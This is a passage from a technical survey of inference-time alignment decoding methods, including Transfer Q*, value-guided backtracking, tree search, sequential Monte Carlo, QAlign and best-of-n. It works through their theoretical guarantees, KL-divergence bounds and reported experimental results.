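Suppose the aligned model is exactly the tilted distribution for the target reward, with reward weight b. At each token, Transfer Q* tilts this model again, using its mean values and a second weight, a. Chakraborty and colleagues bound the difference between the best possible expected reward and the decoder's expected reward:

$$R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{decoder}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^{*}\,\|\,p)-\frac{h}{a}$$

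Here ρ* is a distribution with the highest expected reward, and h is the expected KL divergence between the decoder's next-token probabilities and the aligned model's, summed over the response.

1. The aligned model maximises expected reward minus 1/b times its KL divergence from p. It must score at least as well on this objective as ρ*, so its expected reward is at most KL(ρ*‖p)/b below the best.
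2. At each token, the second tilt maximises the aligned model's mean value minus a KL penalty. It could have left the probabilities unchanged, so any change must raise the mean value by at least the penalty. Adding up these gains gives h/a.

The second part means that exact mean values never make a model worse on average. The same argument applies to controlled decoding, with the reference model in place of the aligned one. In the small tree, the reference model's expected reward is 0.30, and decoding greedily with its mean values raises this to 0.6. Even with this guarantee, the decoder can end up far from the best response.

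The first term of the bound usually grows with length. If ρ* always returns one response of 200 tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.9, KL(ρ*‖p) is 21 nats. With b = 10, the first term is 2.1, which alone makes the bound uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With b = 100, it is 0.21.

The theorem applies only when the aligned model was trained on the target reward. If the model was trained on a different reward, Transfer Q* has to reweight the completions to correct for the difference. The theorem also assumes exact mean values, but the experiments used one sampled completion per token.

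Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the decoder's KL divergence from the reference model is at most (b + aT)r_max for rewards between 0 and r_max. This grows with the number of tokens T, but a closer look at the proof removes that dependence. Let M_t be the aligned model's mean reward after the first t tokens of y. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the normalising constant at each step is at least e^{aM_{t−1}}. The ratio of the decoder's probability to the aligned model's then satisfies

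$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{decoder}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y)}\ \le\ a\sum_{t=1}^{T}(M_t-M_{t-1})=a\,(r(y)-M_0)\ \le\ a\,r_{\max}$$

The total KL divergence is therefore at most (a + b)r_max for any length. The published proof gets the factor T by replacing each normalising constant with its lowest possible value, 1. The tighter bound needs exact mean values, so it doesn't apply to the noisy estimates in the experiments.

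#### SITAlign

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) extends Transfer Q* to several rewards. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. SITAlign estimates the values with Transfer Q*. Each constraint has a multiplier that determines how much its reward counts at the current token.

If the best multipliers are known, the bound has the same form as the bound for Transfer Q*, but it measures the shortfall on the Lagrangian, which combines the main reward, the KL penalty and the weighted constraints. A decoder can score well on this combination by exceeding the optimum on helpfulness while missing the harmlessness threshold, so a small shortfall does not guarantee that the constraints hold. The KL bound again contains a term that grows with T. The argument that removed this term for Transfer Q* does not directly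 apply here, because SITAlign estimates new multipliers at every token.

A second theorem bounds the performance lost by estimating the multipliers. The bound includes the largest threshold times the largest size of the multipliers, and this term doesn't shrink as the estimates improve. The term also depends on where the score scale places zero, which is arbitrary. In one experiment, the harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, with a threshold of −12. Adding 36 to the scores and the threshold would leave the problem unchanged but move the threshold from −12 to 24.

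#### PITA

PITA learns from preferences between two responses instead of from a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. Bobbili and colleagues compare sampled completions with the greedy completion of the same prefix. The greedy completion's reward is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels, and the preference probabilities are enough to compute the exact next-token rule.

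In practice, PITA's network predicts the average preference for a prefix's completions, and the decoder converts this average into a value. This has the same problem as using mean rewards. In the small tree with β = 10, if the greedy completion has a reward of 0, the conversion gives A a probability of 0.9% instead of 89%.

The guarantee for PITA concerns the total loss on the KL-regularised objective over K rounds of learning. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that the features and weights are bounded. After n preference comparisons, the loss in a round is at most of order

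$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}n}+\lambda B^{2}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. B limits the size of the weights, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the estimate. A further factor, which Bobbili and colleagues assume to be bounded, measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that the decoder might produce. The loss tends to zero only if λ shrinks as n grows and this factor stays bounded.

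The number of tokens does not appear in the bound. The theorem applies to policies of the exact tilted form, so it covers errors in the learned preferences but not errors from averaging those preferences over completions. The constant γ can also make the bound very weak, because γ depends on the largest possible size of the reward. When that size is 1, 1/γ² is about 26, but when it is 10, 1/γ² is about 485 million.

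Bobbili and colleagues tested PITA with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They compared it with Q#, which learns the distribution of rewards after each prefix and can therefore estimate the exact soft value.

| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.1% | n/a |
| Q#, correct answers as reward | 78.4% | 2.65 |
| Q#, reward learned from preferences | 67.2% | 2.48 |
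| PITA | 77.1% | 6.15 |

With a learned reward, Q# did worse than the reference model alone, so a principled value function does not protect against a poor reward. PITA was nearly as accurate as Q# was with correct rewards, but moved more than twice as far from the reference model.

### How small errors compound

None of these bounds covers values that are slightly wrong at every token. Suppose each estimate of V_β is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Each next-token probability is then within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its correct value, and the probability of a whole response of T tokens is within a factor of (1 + ε)^{2T}. With 1% errors and 200 tokens, a response could be about 53 times too likely or too unlikely.

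Errors compound this badly only if they are all in the same direction, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that simple errors can do serious damage. In one example, a model picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and a response is valid if it contains no c. The estimated value function is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is a. With ε = 0.1, the decoder chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This adds only about two extra a's over 100 tokens, which is well within normal variation, but about 240 over 10,000 tokens, which is nearly five standard deviations.

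All of these responses are valid, so the error distorts the distribution without lowering the reward. In their other example, the error also lowers the reward. The reference model produces random bits, the reward is the share of ones, and the tilted distribution makes each bit a one with probability 0.73. The estimated value at each token is the correct value for the previous token, so it gives no information about the bit the decoder is choosing. The decoder therefore chooses a one only half the time, even though the estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of two.

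Errors in the value estimates do not compound if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's value is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the reference probabilities. Consistent estimates are the exact values for some other reward. Multiplying the decoder's next-token probabilities cancels the errors at intermediate tokens, so the error in a full sequence's probability depends only on how that reward differs from the proxy reward.

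One way to get consistent values is to divide a prefix's probability under an aligned model by its probability under the reference model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why such implicit value functions have seemed more effective than separately trained ones. Training a network to predict rewards does not ensure that its values are consistent.

### How backtracking helps

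A process verifier is any model that scores unfinished responses, and a value function is one kind. Botta and colleagues showed how inefficient search can be without a process verifier. They also had some success combining a trained verifier with a decoder that sometimes deletes tokens, but Rohatgi and colleagues note that the decoder's rules for when and how often to backtrack relied on several hand-chosen settings.

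VGB treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes and uses an estimated value function V̂ to determine when to backtrack.

1. The walk starts at the empty prefix.
2. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 1/2.
3. Otherwise, it either deletes the last token or adds a new one. Deleting has weight V̂(current prefix), and adding token v has weight p(v | current prefix) · V̂(extended prefix).
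4. After a set number of steps, the walk stops. If it has not reached a complete response, it starts again.

Between a prefix u and its extension uv, the walk moves equally often in both directions in the long run. This is because the two moves have the same weight once each is multiplied by the reference probability of its starting prefix:

$$p(u)\cdot p(v\mid u)\,\hat V(uv)=p(uv)\cdot\hat V(uv)$$

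The long-run probability of any prefix is therefore proportional to the total weight of its connections. A complete response y has only one connection, with weight p(y)V̂(y). If the decoder uses the true e^{βr(y)} for complete responses, their long-run probabilities match the tilted distribution exactly, even when the values of unfinished prefixes are wrong.

In the example with delayed values, the quality of the latest bit first affects the walk's choice between deleting that bit and adding another. Away from the ends of the response, when the walk moves, it deletes the latest bit 65% of the time if that bit is a zero and 41% of the time if it is a one.

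Value errors now make decoding slower instead of less accurate. If every intermediate estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the walk needs on the order of T²(1 + ε)⁴ steps for a response of T tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may end at an unfinished prefix, and restarting it until it reaches a complete response raises the total to order T³. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a modified walk reduces this to order T². For 200 tokens, T² is 40,000 steps, compared with 200 for ordinary sampling.

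Large errors can make the walk impractically slow. Suppose VGB uses the exponentiated mean values in the small tree with β = 10, so the value of A is too low by a factor of about 800. In the long run, the walk still gives A c1 the right probability among complete responses, 0.89. But when it moves from the empty prefix, it chooses A only 1% of the time, and after reaching A, it returns to the empty prefix about once in 800 moves.

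When the value estimates are accurate only on average and the true final reward is unavailable, VGB guarantees only that most responses from the tilted distribution get at least a certain fraction of their correct probability. Running best-of-n on VGB's outputs can therefore approach the tilted distribution's expected reward if rewards are 0 or 1 and the decoder can check them. But the constants are large. For 200 tokens and ε = 0.1, the proof requires about 270,000 outputs to keep the loss in expected reward below 0.2.

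### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with ordinary value-guided sampling, which never backtracks. On the task with a, b and c, they trained the value functions instead of inserting errors by hand. VGB's outputs were closer to the tilted distribution than ordinary sampling's, and its advantage grew with length. On a task where the value was hard to learn at many positions but easy at others, VGB also took less time to find a correct response.

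The results with pretrained language models were more mixed. In one task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small model, wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. It did no better on the types of object in the test cases, and the share of distinct test cases was nearly the same.

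VGB can also improve on locally constrained decoding without a trained value function. Rohatgi and colleagues asked for 32-token sentences without the letter "e". They set the value of any prefix without an "e" to α^(remaining tokens), where α is a rough guess at the chance of avoiding the letter at each token. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from locally constrained decoding over a wide range of α.

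To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete response in these experiments, which they acknowledge can bias the output. In the small tree with mean values, the first complete response starts with A only about 2% of the time, compared with 89% in the long run. Stopping early therefore loses most of the correction when the value function is badly wrong about an early token.

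## How close do tree search and repeated sampling come to the reward optimum?

Decoders that devote extra computation to many candidates reach clearly higher rewards than greedy decoding or ordinary beam search. Researchers almost never know how much higher the reward could go. For small models and short texts, they have measured the distance to the tilted distribution instead.

Welleck and colleagues distinguish algorithms that maximise a score from algorithms that sample from a target distribution. This section covers both kinds.

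| Method | Optimum it aims at | Result with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Top-scoring sequence | The best sequence the reference model can produce |
| Beam search on a reward or value | Top-scoring sequence | The best sequence, if the beam can hold every prefix |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Top-scoring sequence | The best sequence in the tree, if the search uses the real reward for complete responses |
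| Sequential Monte Carlo | Tilted distribution | Exact samples |
| Markov chain revision | Tilted distribution | Exact samples |

### Why the gap to the best reward is rarely known

Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* that exact search for the most probable sequence relies on a prefix's probability being an upper bound on the probability of all its continuations. Rewards provide no such bound. In the small tree from the first section, a search that has found B c1, with a reward of 0.6, can't discard A, because A might have a continuation with a reward of 1. Without further knowledge of the reward, the only safe upper bound for any prefix is the highest possible reward, so the search can't discard any prefix.

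The gap between the decoder's output and the optimum is known to be zero when the decoder reaches the reward's known maximum, for example when a checker confirms that a program passes every test. A trained reward model usually has no known maximum, but a longer search can still give a lower bound on the gap by finding a sequence with a higher reward.

### Beam search on a reward or value

The simplest change to beam search is to rank prefixes by a value function as well as by probability. Value-guided beam search, one of the methods Leblond and colleagues tested, uses a weighted sum of each prefix's estimated value and its log-probability per token.

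Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, work with chunks of several tokens:

1. The search keeps W partial responses.
2. The reference model samples K continuations of each, all L tokens long.
3. The search scores the WK results and keeps the best W.
4. When all W responses are complete, it returns the one with the highest score.

This method is best-of-n with n = K when W = 1 and chunks are long enough to hold a whole response. It is ordinary beam search on the new score when chunks are one token long and every possible token is included.

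Shorter chunks let the search abandon poor responses early, but it relies entirely on the value function to identify them. If the search keeps one prefix in the small tree and samples ten candidates for each token, it generates 20 tokens in total, the same as best-of-ten.

| Method | Expected reward, ten candidates | Unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.78 | 1 |
| One-token chunks, ranked by mean reward | 0.60 | 0.6 |
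| One-token chunks, ranked by best possible reward | 0.65 | 1 |

A search that ranks by mean reward chooses B, so more candidates never help. One that ranks by the best possible reward chooses A, but then gets no reward if its ten draws miss c1. Best-of-ten does better because it can return B c1 if it misses A c1.

Zhou and colleagues get their values from two small language models, one tuned on preferences and one untuned. They score a prefix by the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the untuned one. If the tuning was optimal, this score equals the prefix's soft value for completions by the small untuned model, up to a scale and a constant. But the search uses the score to steer a different, larger model, whose completions may earn different rewards.

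In the experiments, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to continue film reviews positively and summarise Reddit posts. A separate "gold" reward model produced the preferences for tuning and also scored the results. With W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, chunk search beat best-of-16 on summarisation for every large model. The best split of the same budget was one prefix with 16 continuations for reviews and eight prefixes with two continuations each for summaries.

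Zhou and colleagues also tested their search on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against its own. Guidance from a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The search maximised a different score from both the win rates and the gold rewards, so neither measures its search gap.

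### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search looks several tokens ahead before it commits to one, and it spends most of its effort on the branches that look best. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to models fine-tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. PPO also trains a value network for unfinished text, which developers usually discard. To choose each token, the search runs a number of simulations with four stages:

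1. **Select.** Starting from the current prefix, follow the most promising token at each step until reaching a prefix that the search has not yet explored.
2. **Expand.** Add that prefix's k most probable next tokens to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the prefix with the value network, or with the real reward if the response is complete.
4. **Back up.** Update the average value and the visit count of every prefix on the path.

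The most promising token a after prefix s is the one with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the token's estimated value and p is its probability under the model. N(s) is the number of visits to the prefix, and N(s,a) is the number of visits to the token. The constant c sets how much the search explores. After the last simulation, the decoder chooses the next token according to the visit counts.

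The second term keeps growing for any token the search isn't visiting, so every token in the tree eventually gets more visits. Tokens with lower values receive a shrinking share of visits, roughly in proportion to 1/√N(s). With unlimited simulations and real rewards at the end, the averages therefore approach the best reward in the tree. The tree contains only the k most probable tokens at each step, so it may not contain the best sequence. Liu and colleagues also subtract PPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, so their search maximises a penalised reward.

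At a finite budget, a misleading value estimate can still determine which sequence the search returns. In the small tree, suppose the search uses mean rewards as values, sets c = 1 and breaks ties at random. After 50 simulations, it has tried five of A's ten continuations, so it has found A c1 in half of runs, but it returns A c1 in only 30%. When it finds A c1 late, B already has more visits and still has the most at the end, so the search chooses B.

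Liu and colleagues used tree search, with 50 simulations per token and k = 50, to steer text towards a chosen sentiment. It succeeded 86.7% of the time for positive sentiment, compared with 52.4% for ordinary sampling from the same PPO model and 51.5% for best-of-50. For negative sentiment, the figures were 91.1%, 65.3% and 65.6%. On a second task, tree search reduced the average of the highest toxicity scores from 0.188 to 0.124, while best-of-20 reduced it to 0.178.

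The best-of-n results are suspiciously poor. If about half of all samples succeed, 50 samples will usually include a success, unless the failures are concentrated on certain prompts. Liu and colleagues chose among the samples using the value network instead of the sentiment classifier or the reward, and the network seems to have ranked complete texts poorly. The comparison shows that tree search made better use of this value network, but not that it beats best-of-n on the real reward.

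The gain was much smaller for a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, where tree search raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753. Replacing the value network with the reward model lowered the average to 1.700, slightly worse than no search. By a simple count, 50 simulations per token make decoding about 100 times slower, although the search can reuse part of the tree for the next token.

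### A comparison at equal budgets

Leblond and colleagues compared several of these methods on English–German and English–French translation. Their Transformer models are small by current standards, but few studies report the search objective at so many budgets. The objective was multilingual BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal vectors to match each word of a translation with the most similar word of the source sentence. A decoder can therefore compute it without a human translation.

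| Method | Model calls per token | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 83.02 | 84.22 |
| Beam search on probability | 4 | 83.40 | 84.48 |
| Value-guided beam search | 50 | 85.10 | 85.80 |
| Tree search with a value network | 50 | 84.97 | 86.31 |
| Best-of-n, ranked by the value network | 50 | 84.49 | 85.68 |
| Best-of-n, ranked by the score | 50 | 85.11 | 86.12 |

Random text scores about 68, so the differences between methods are larger than they look. Best-of-n gained 0.4 to 0.6 points from using the score itself instead of a learned estimate. Tree search did even better when it finished each prefix greedily and scored the result, reaching 85.76 for German and 86.87 for French. This version requires considerably more than 50 calls per token.

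Larger budgets favoured plain sampling.

| Calls per token | Value-guided beam, German | Best-of-n, German | Tree search, German | Value-guided beam, French | Best-of-n, French | Tree search, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.48 | 84.25 | 84.47 | 85.38 | 85.35 | 85.76 |
| 50 | 85.10 | 85.10 | 84.97 | 85.80 | 86.12 | 86.31 |
| 100 | 85.39 | 85.40 | 85.14 | 85.78 | 86.44 | 86.51 |
| 300 | 85.79 | 85.89 | 85.27 | 85.79 | 86.90 | 86.66 |

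Best-of-n was still improving at 300 calls, while value-guided beam search had stopped improving on French at about 50. One likely reason is that this version of tree search uses the value network even for complete translations, whereas best-of-n evaluates every candidate with the actual score. With unlimited simulations, the tree search would approach the translation with the highest predicted value, which may not have the highest score.

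The table also gives a minimum for the search gap. Best-of-n averaged 86.90 on French translations, so the best possible translations must average at least that much. At the same budget, value-guided beam search therefore fell at least 1.11 points short of the optimum, and tree search at least 0.24. The experiment gives no upper bound on either gap.

Value-guided search had little or no advantage when the goal was BLEU. On English–German, beam search on probability scored 27.75, tree search 27.47 and value-guided beam search 27.17. The value network has to predict BLEU without the human reference translation, and its average error was 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leblond and colleagues found nearly the same error, 0.111, when the translation was already complete. When they also gave the network the reference, the error for complete translations fell to 0.002. The error therefore came mainly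 from the missing reference rather than from predicting how an unfinished translation would end.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also keeps several partial responses, but it selects them at random in proportion to their weights. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues use it to sample from a tilted distribution. They call the value function for unfinished text a twist function, written ψ.

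1. Extend each of K prefixes by one token sampled from the reference model.
2. Give each prefix the weight ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix), which is large if the new token improved its prospects.
3. Draw K prefixes from this set in proportion to the weights, with replacement. Promising prefixes may appear several times, and others disappear.
4. At the last token, use the real e^{βr} in place of ψ for the complete response.
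5. Return one of the K responses, drawn in proportion to the final weights.

The final step corrects for errors in ψ, so the output approaches the tilted distribution as K grows, provided that ψ is nonzero for every prefix the tilted distribution can produce. Without the resampling in step 3, the method draws K complete responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^{βr}, which is a softer version of best-of-n.

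With few prefixes, a bad twist function can make resampling harmful. If ψ is the exponential of the mean reward in the small tree with β = 10, it is about 150 times larger for B than for A. With K = 10, resampling removes nearly every copy of A, and the ten final responses include A c1 only about 2% of the time, compared with 46% for ten complete draws without resampling. With K = 3,000, at least one copy of A c1 survives about 95% of the time, and its large final weight makes up for its rarity.

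A good twist function can also choose the tokens, with ψ serving as the estimated value in the exact next-token rule from the previous section. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The target was stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic, which can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples to find. Sampling from the reference model without resampling generally found none. Resampling with a learned twist function eventually came close to the target distribution, and letting the twist function choose the tokens did so with far fewer samples. When the twist function chose the tokens, adding resampling made no visible difference.

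### Revising a complete response

A Markov chain method starts with a complete response and changes it repeatedly. QAlign, from Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current response y.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives y′.
3. Accept y′ with the probability below, and otherwise keep y.

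$$\min\left(1,\ e^{\beta(r(y')-r(y))}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

Here |y| is the length of y. If the lengths are equal, the method always accepts a higher reward and sometimes accepts a lower one. The reference model's probabilities cancel in this formula because that model writes the new endings. QAlign therefore needs only generated text and rewards, not a value function or access to the model's probabilities.

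The chain converges to the tilted distribution from any starting response, but the proof doesn't bound the number of steps needed. In the small tree with β = 10, the chain is at A c1 with probability 0.38 after ten steps and 0.87 after a hundred, compared with 0.89 in the limit. Leaving B c1 is the slow part, because the chain has to pick the first position and the reference model then has to generate A c1, which happens about once every 33 steps.

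Early mistakes are also a problem in long responses. In a 200-token response, only one step in 20 starts within the first ten tokens, and after such a step the model must write a good response almost from scratch. VGB, the backtracking method from the previous section, can use a value function to decide when to go back, but it moves only one token at a time.

Each revision rewrites half the response on average, so QAlign generates about half as many tokens as best-of-n for the same number of responses. But it can't generate the responses in parallel, because each revision starts from the previous result.

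Faria and Smith report accuracy instead of the reward reached. They used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model, with 1,024 responses per question on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. For most questions, QAlign's final answer is the most common one in the chain. QAlign's average accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 53.5% for best-of-n, 62.3% for a majority vote over ordinary samples and 59.2% for a vote weighted by e^{βr}.

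The weighted vote is the most informative comparison because it targets the same tilted distribution as QAlign. With the same β, the two methods should give the same answers in the limit. The difference of 7.9 percentage points therefore suggests that at least one was still far from converging after 1,024 responses, though accuracy alone can't show which.

### Measuring the distance to the tilted distribution

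Zhao and colleagues measure how close a method has come by bracketing the normalising constant Z_β between two estimates. Sequential Monte Carlo produces one estimate, Ẑ, as a by-product: it averages the weights at each step and multiplies the averages. The expected value of Ẑ is exactly Z_β for any number of samples, but log Ẑ is too low on average, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.

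An estimate that is too high requires one exact sample from the tilted distribution. The method includes this sample among the K sequences and makes sure that at least one copy survives each resampling. Writing E* for the average over such runs,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z]\ \le\ \log Z_\beta\ \le\ \mathbb{E}^{*}[\log\hat Z]$$

The two bounds meet as K grows. For any K, the difference between them is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the method's output and the tilted distribution. A small difference therefore proves that the output is close to the tilted distribution.

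In the small tree with β = 2, log Z_β is 0.84. With a single draw from the reference model, the lower and upper bounds on it are 0.60 and 1.07, so the two divergences add up to at most 0.47 nats. With two draws and no resampling, the bounds are 0.71 and 0.97, so their sum is at most 0.26 nats.

Once the bounds on Z_β are tight, the same approach can evaluate any method whose output probabilities are computable. Zhao and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with PPO and with DPG, another training method, against decoders that sample one token at a time with a learned twist function. The twist functions in the table come from either contrastive learning, which is Zhao and colleagues' own method, or FUDGE, an older one. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the method's output to the target, then the divergence from the target to the output, both in nats.

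| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, contrastive twist | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Decoding, FUDGE twist | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Fine-tuning, DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Fine-tuning, PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

The reward in these tasks is a log-probability, such as the one a classifier assigns to the story being toxic, and β is 1. The first number therefore equals the method's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective from the first section. The best decoder falls short by about 1.1 on toxic stories and 0.55 on reviews. In the third task, the method generates 15 tokens that must lead into a given ten-token ending, and the best method is 13 nats from the target.

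PPO's second number is higher than its first on toxic stories, which suggests that PPO misses some kinds of story that the target includes. This would not show up in the average reward.

The upper bound requires an exact sample, which isn't always available. Rejection sampling provided one for the toxic stories and the reviews, and for the missing text, an ordinary sample from the model contains one. Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples for toxic stories when they raised β to 10. The lower bound is still available in such cases, but it can't prove that a method is close to the target.

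An upper bound on Z_β also limits the best reward. Z_β is a sum of positive terms, so no single term p(y)e^{βr(y)} can exceed it, and every response satisfies

$$r(y)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log Z_\beta+\log\frac{1}{p(y)}\right)$$

In the small tree with β = 10, log Z_β is 7.30, so no response with a probability of at least 0.06 can have a reward above 1.01, which is close to the true maximum of 1. The limit is much looser for long text, because the last term grows as the response gets longer and less probable. A larger β would shrink that term but make exact sampling harder.

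## How much optimisation pressure does each decoding method apply?

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as under the reference model, so its output stays fairly close to that model's unless n is very large. Choosing a response one block at a time can move the output much further for the same number of generated tokens. A decoder that always returns the same long sequence moves it even further.

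This movement matters when the score is a proxy reward. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that reward models learn from typical outputs, so their scores are less reliable for responses that the reference model almost never produces. The KL divergence from the reference model counts every change in the output distribution, including changes unrelated to the reward, so it is also useful to measure how rare the returned response's score is among the reference model's own samples.

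### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For each possible response, let u be the probability that a sample from the reference model gets a proxy reward no higher than that response's. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of samples. If no two responses have the same reward and each has only a tiny probability, u for a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

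1. Best-of-n returns the response with the largest u among n draws. This largest u is below some value t only if all n draws are below t, which has probability t^n.
2. The winner's u therefore has the density n u^(n−1), where a single sample's u has density 1.
3. Best-of-n selects only by rank, so this density is also the factor by which it changes a response's probability. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) write the best-of-n distribution in this form in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.
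4. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\;du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last integral is the average of log u for the winner, which is −1/n. The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, drawing ten times as many responses adds only about 2.3 nats.

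### Why the formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula, which researchers long used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The paper also gives an example where the bound is far too high. A model has two possible responses, each with probability 1/2, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^−n. Always returning the better response would give a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so best-of-n stays below that for every n. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91.

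The derivation fails here because each response covers a range of values of u. The better response covers 0.5 to 1, and best-of-n can't favour the top of that range over the bottom because both ends are the same response. Mroueh (2024) turns this observation into a general proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. By the data processing inequality, merging outcomes can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions, and each real response merges a range of values of u.

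The small tree from the first section has only three different rewards, so the formula is too high there as well.

| n | Probability of A c1 | Expected reward | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 2.79 | 3.62 |

The true value can never exceed 2.81 nats, the cost of always returning A c1, while the formula grows without limit.

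The formula is usually accurate for long, open-ended responses. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. If δ is one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats for n = 16, but for n = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, which guarantees little. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 for the capital of France, the formula's value was already well above their tighter bound at around 20 draws.

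They also propose a better estimate, which needs only the reference model's probability ε for the response that best-of-n returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

This estimate treats the returned response as a single block at the top of the ranking and everything below it as continuous. In the small tree at n = 16, it averages 1.48 nats, close to the true value of 1.45. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average is never below the true value. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with the conjecture.

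Published comparisons that use the simple formula therefore overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n, which makes its results look slightly worse than they are.

### The n-fold cap

Best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produces it. For a response of probability p(y), the chance of that is at most n·p(y), so

$$\pi_n(y)\ \le\ n\,p(y)$$

The same limit applies to any group of responses. If the reference model writes something dangerous once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns something dangerous at most 16 times in a million, even if the proxy reward gives those responses the highest scores. This limit doesn't depend on a formula for the KL divergence, and it holds even when rewards are tied.

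The cap also limits which distributions best-of-n can match. In the small tree, the tilted distribution with β = 10 makes A c1 about 14.8 times as likely as the reference model does, so the cap rules out matching that probability with fewer than 15 draws. Best-of-n actually takes 36 draws to return A c1 that often.

A decoder that always returns one fixed sequence is at the other extreme. Its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the sequence's probability:

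$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{1}{p(y)}$$

If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 1/e, or about 37%, the answer has a surprisal of 1 nat per token and 100 nats in total. Because best-of-n can raise an answer's probability at most n-fold, it would need on the order of e^100 samples, about 3 × 10^43, to return this answer reliably. For the same reason, best-of-n rarely finds the best long response or the one that exploits a reward model most effectively.

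Mroueh's proof covers several ways to compare distributions besides KL divergence, and each bound is exact when there are no ties and every individual response has negligible probability.

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.26 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.78 | 0.99 |
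| Hellinger | 2(√n−1)²/(n+1) | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − log n | 12.2 | 992 |
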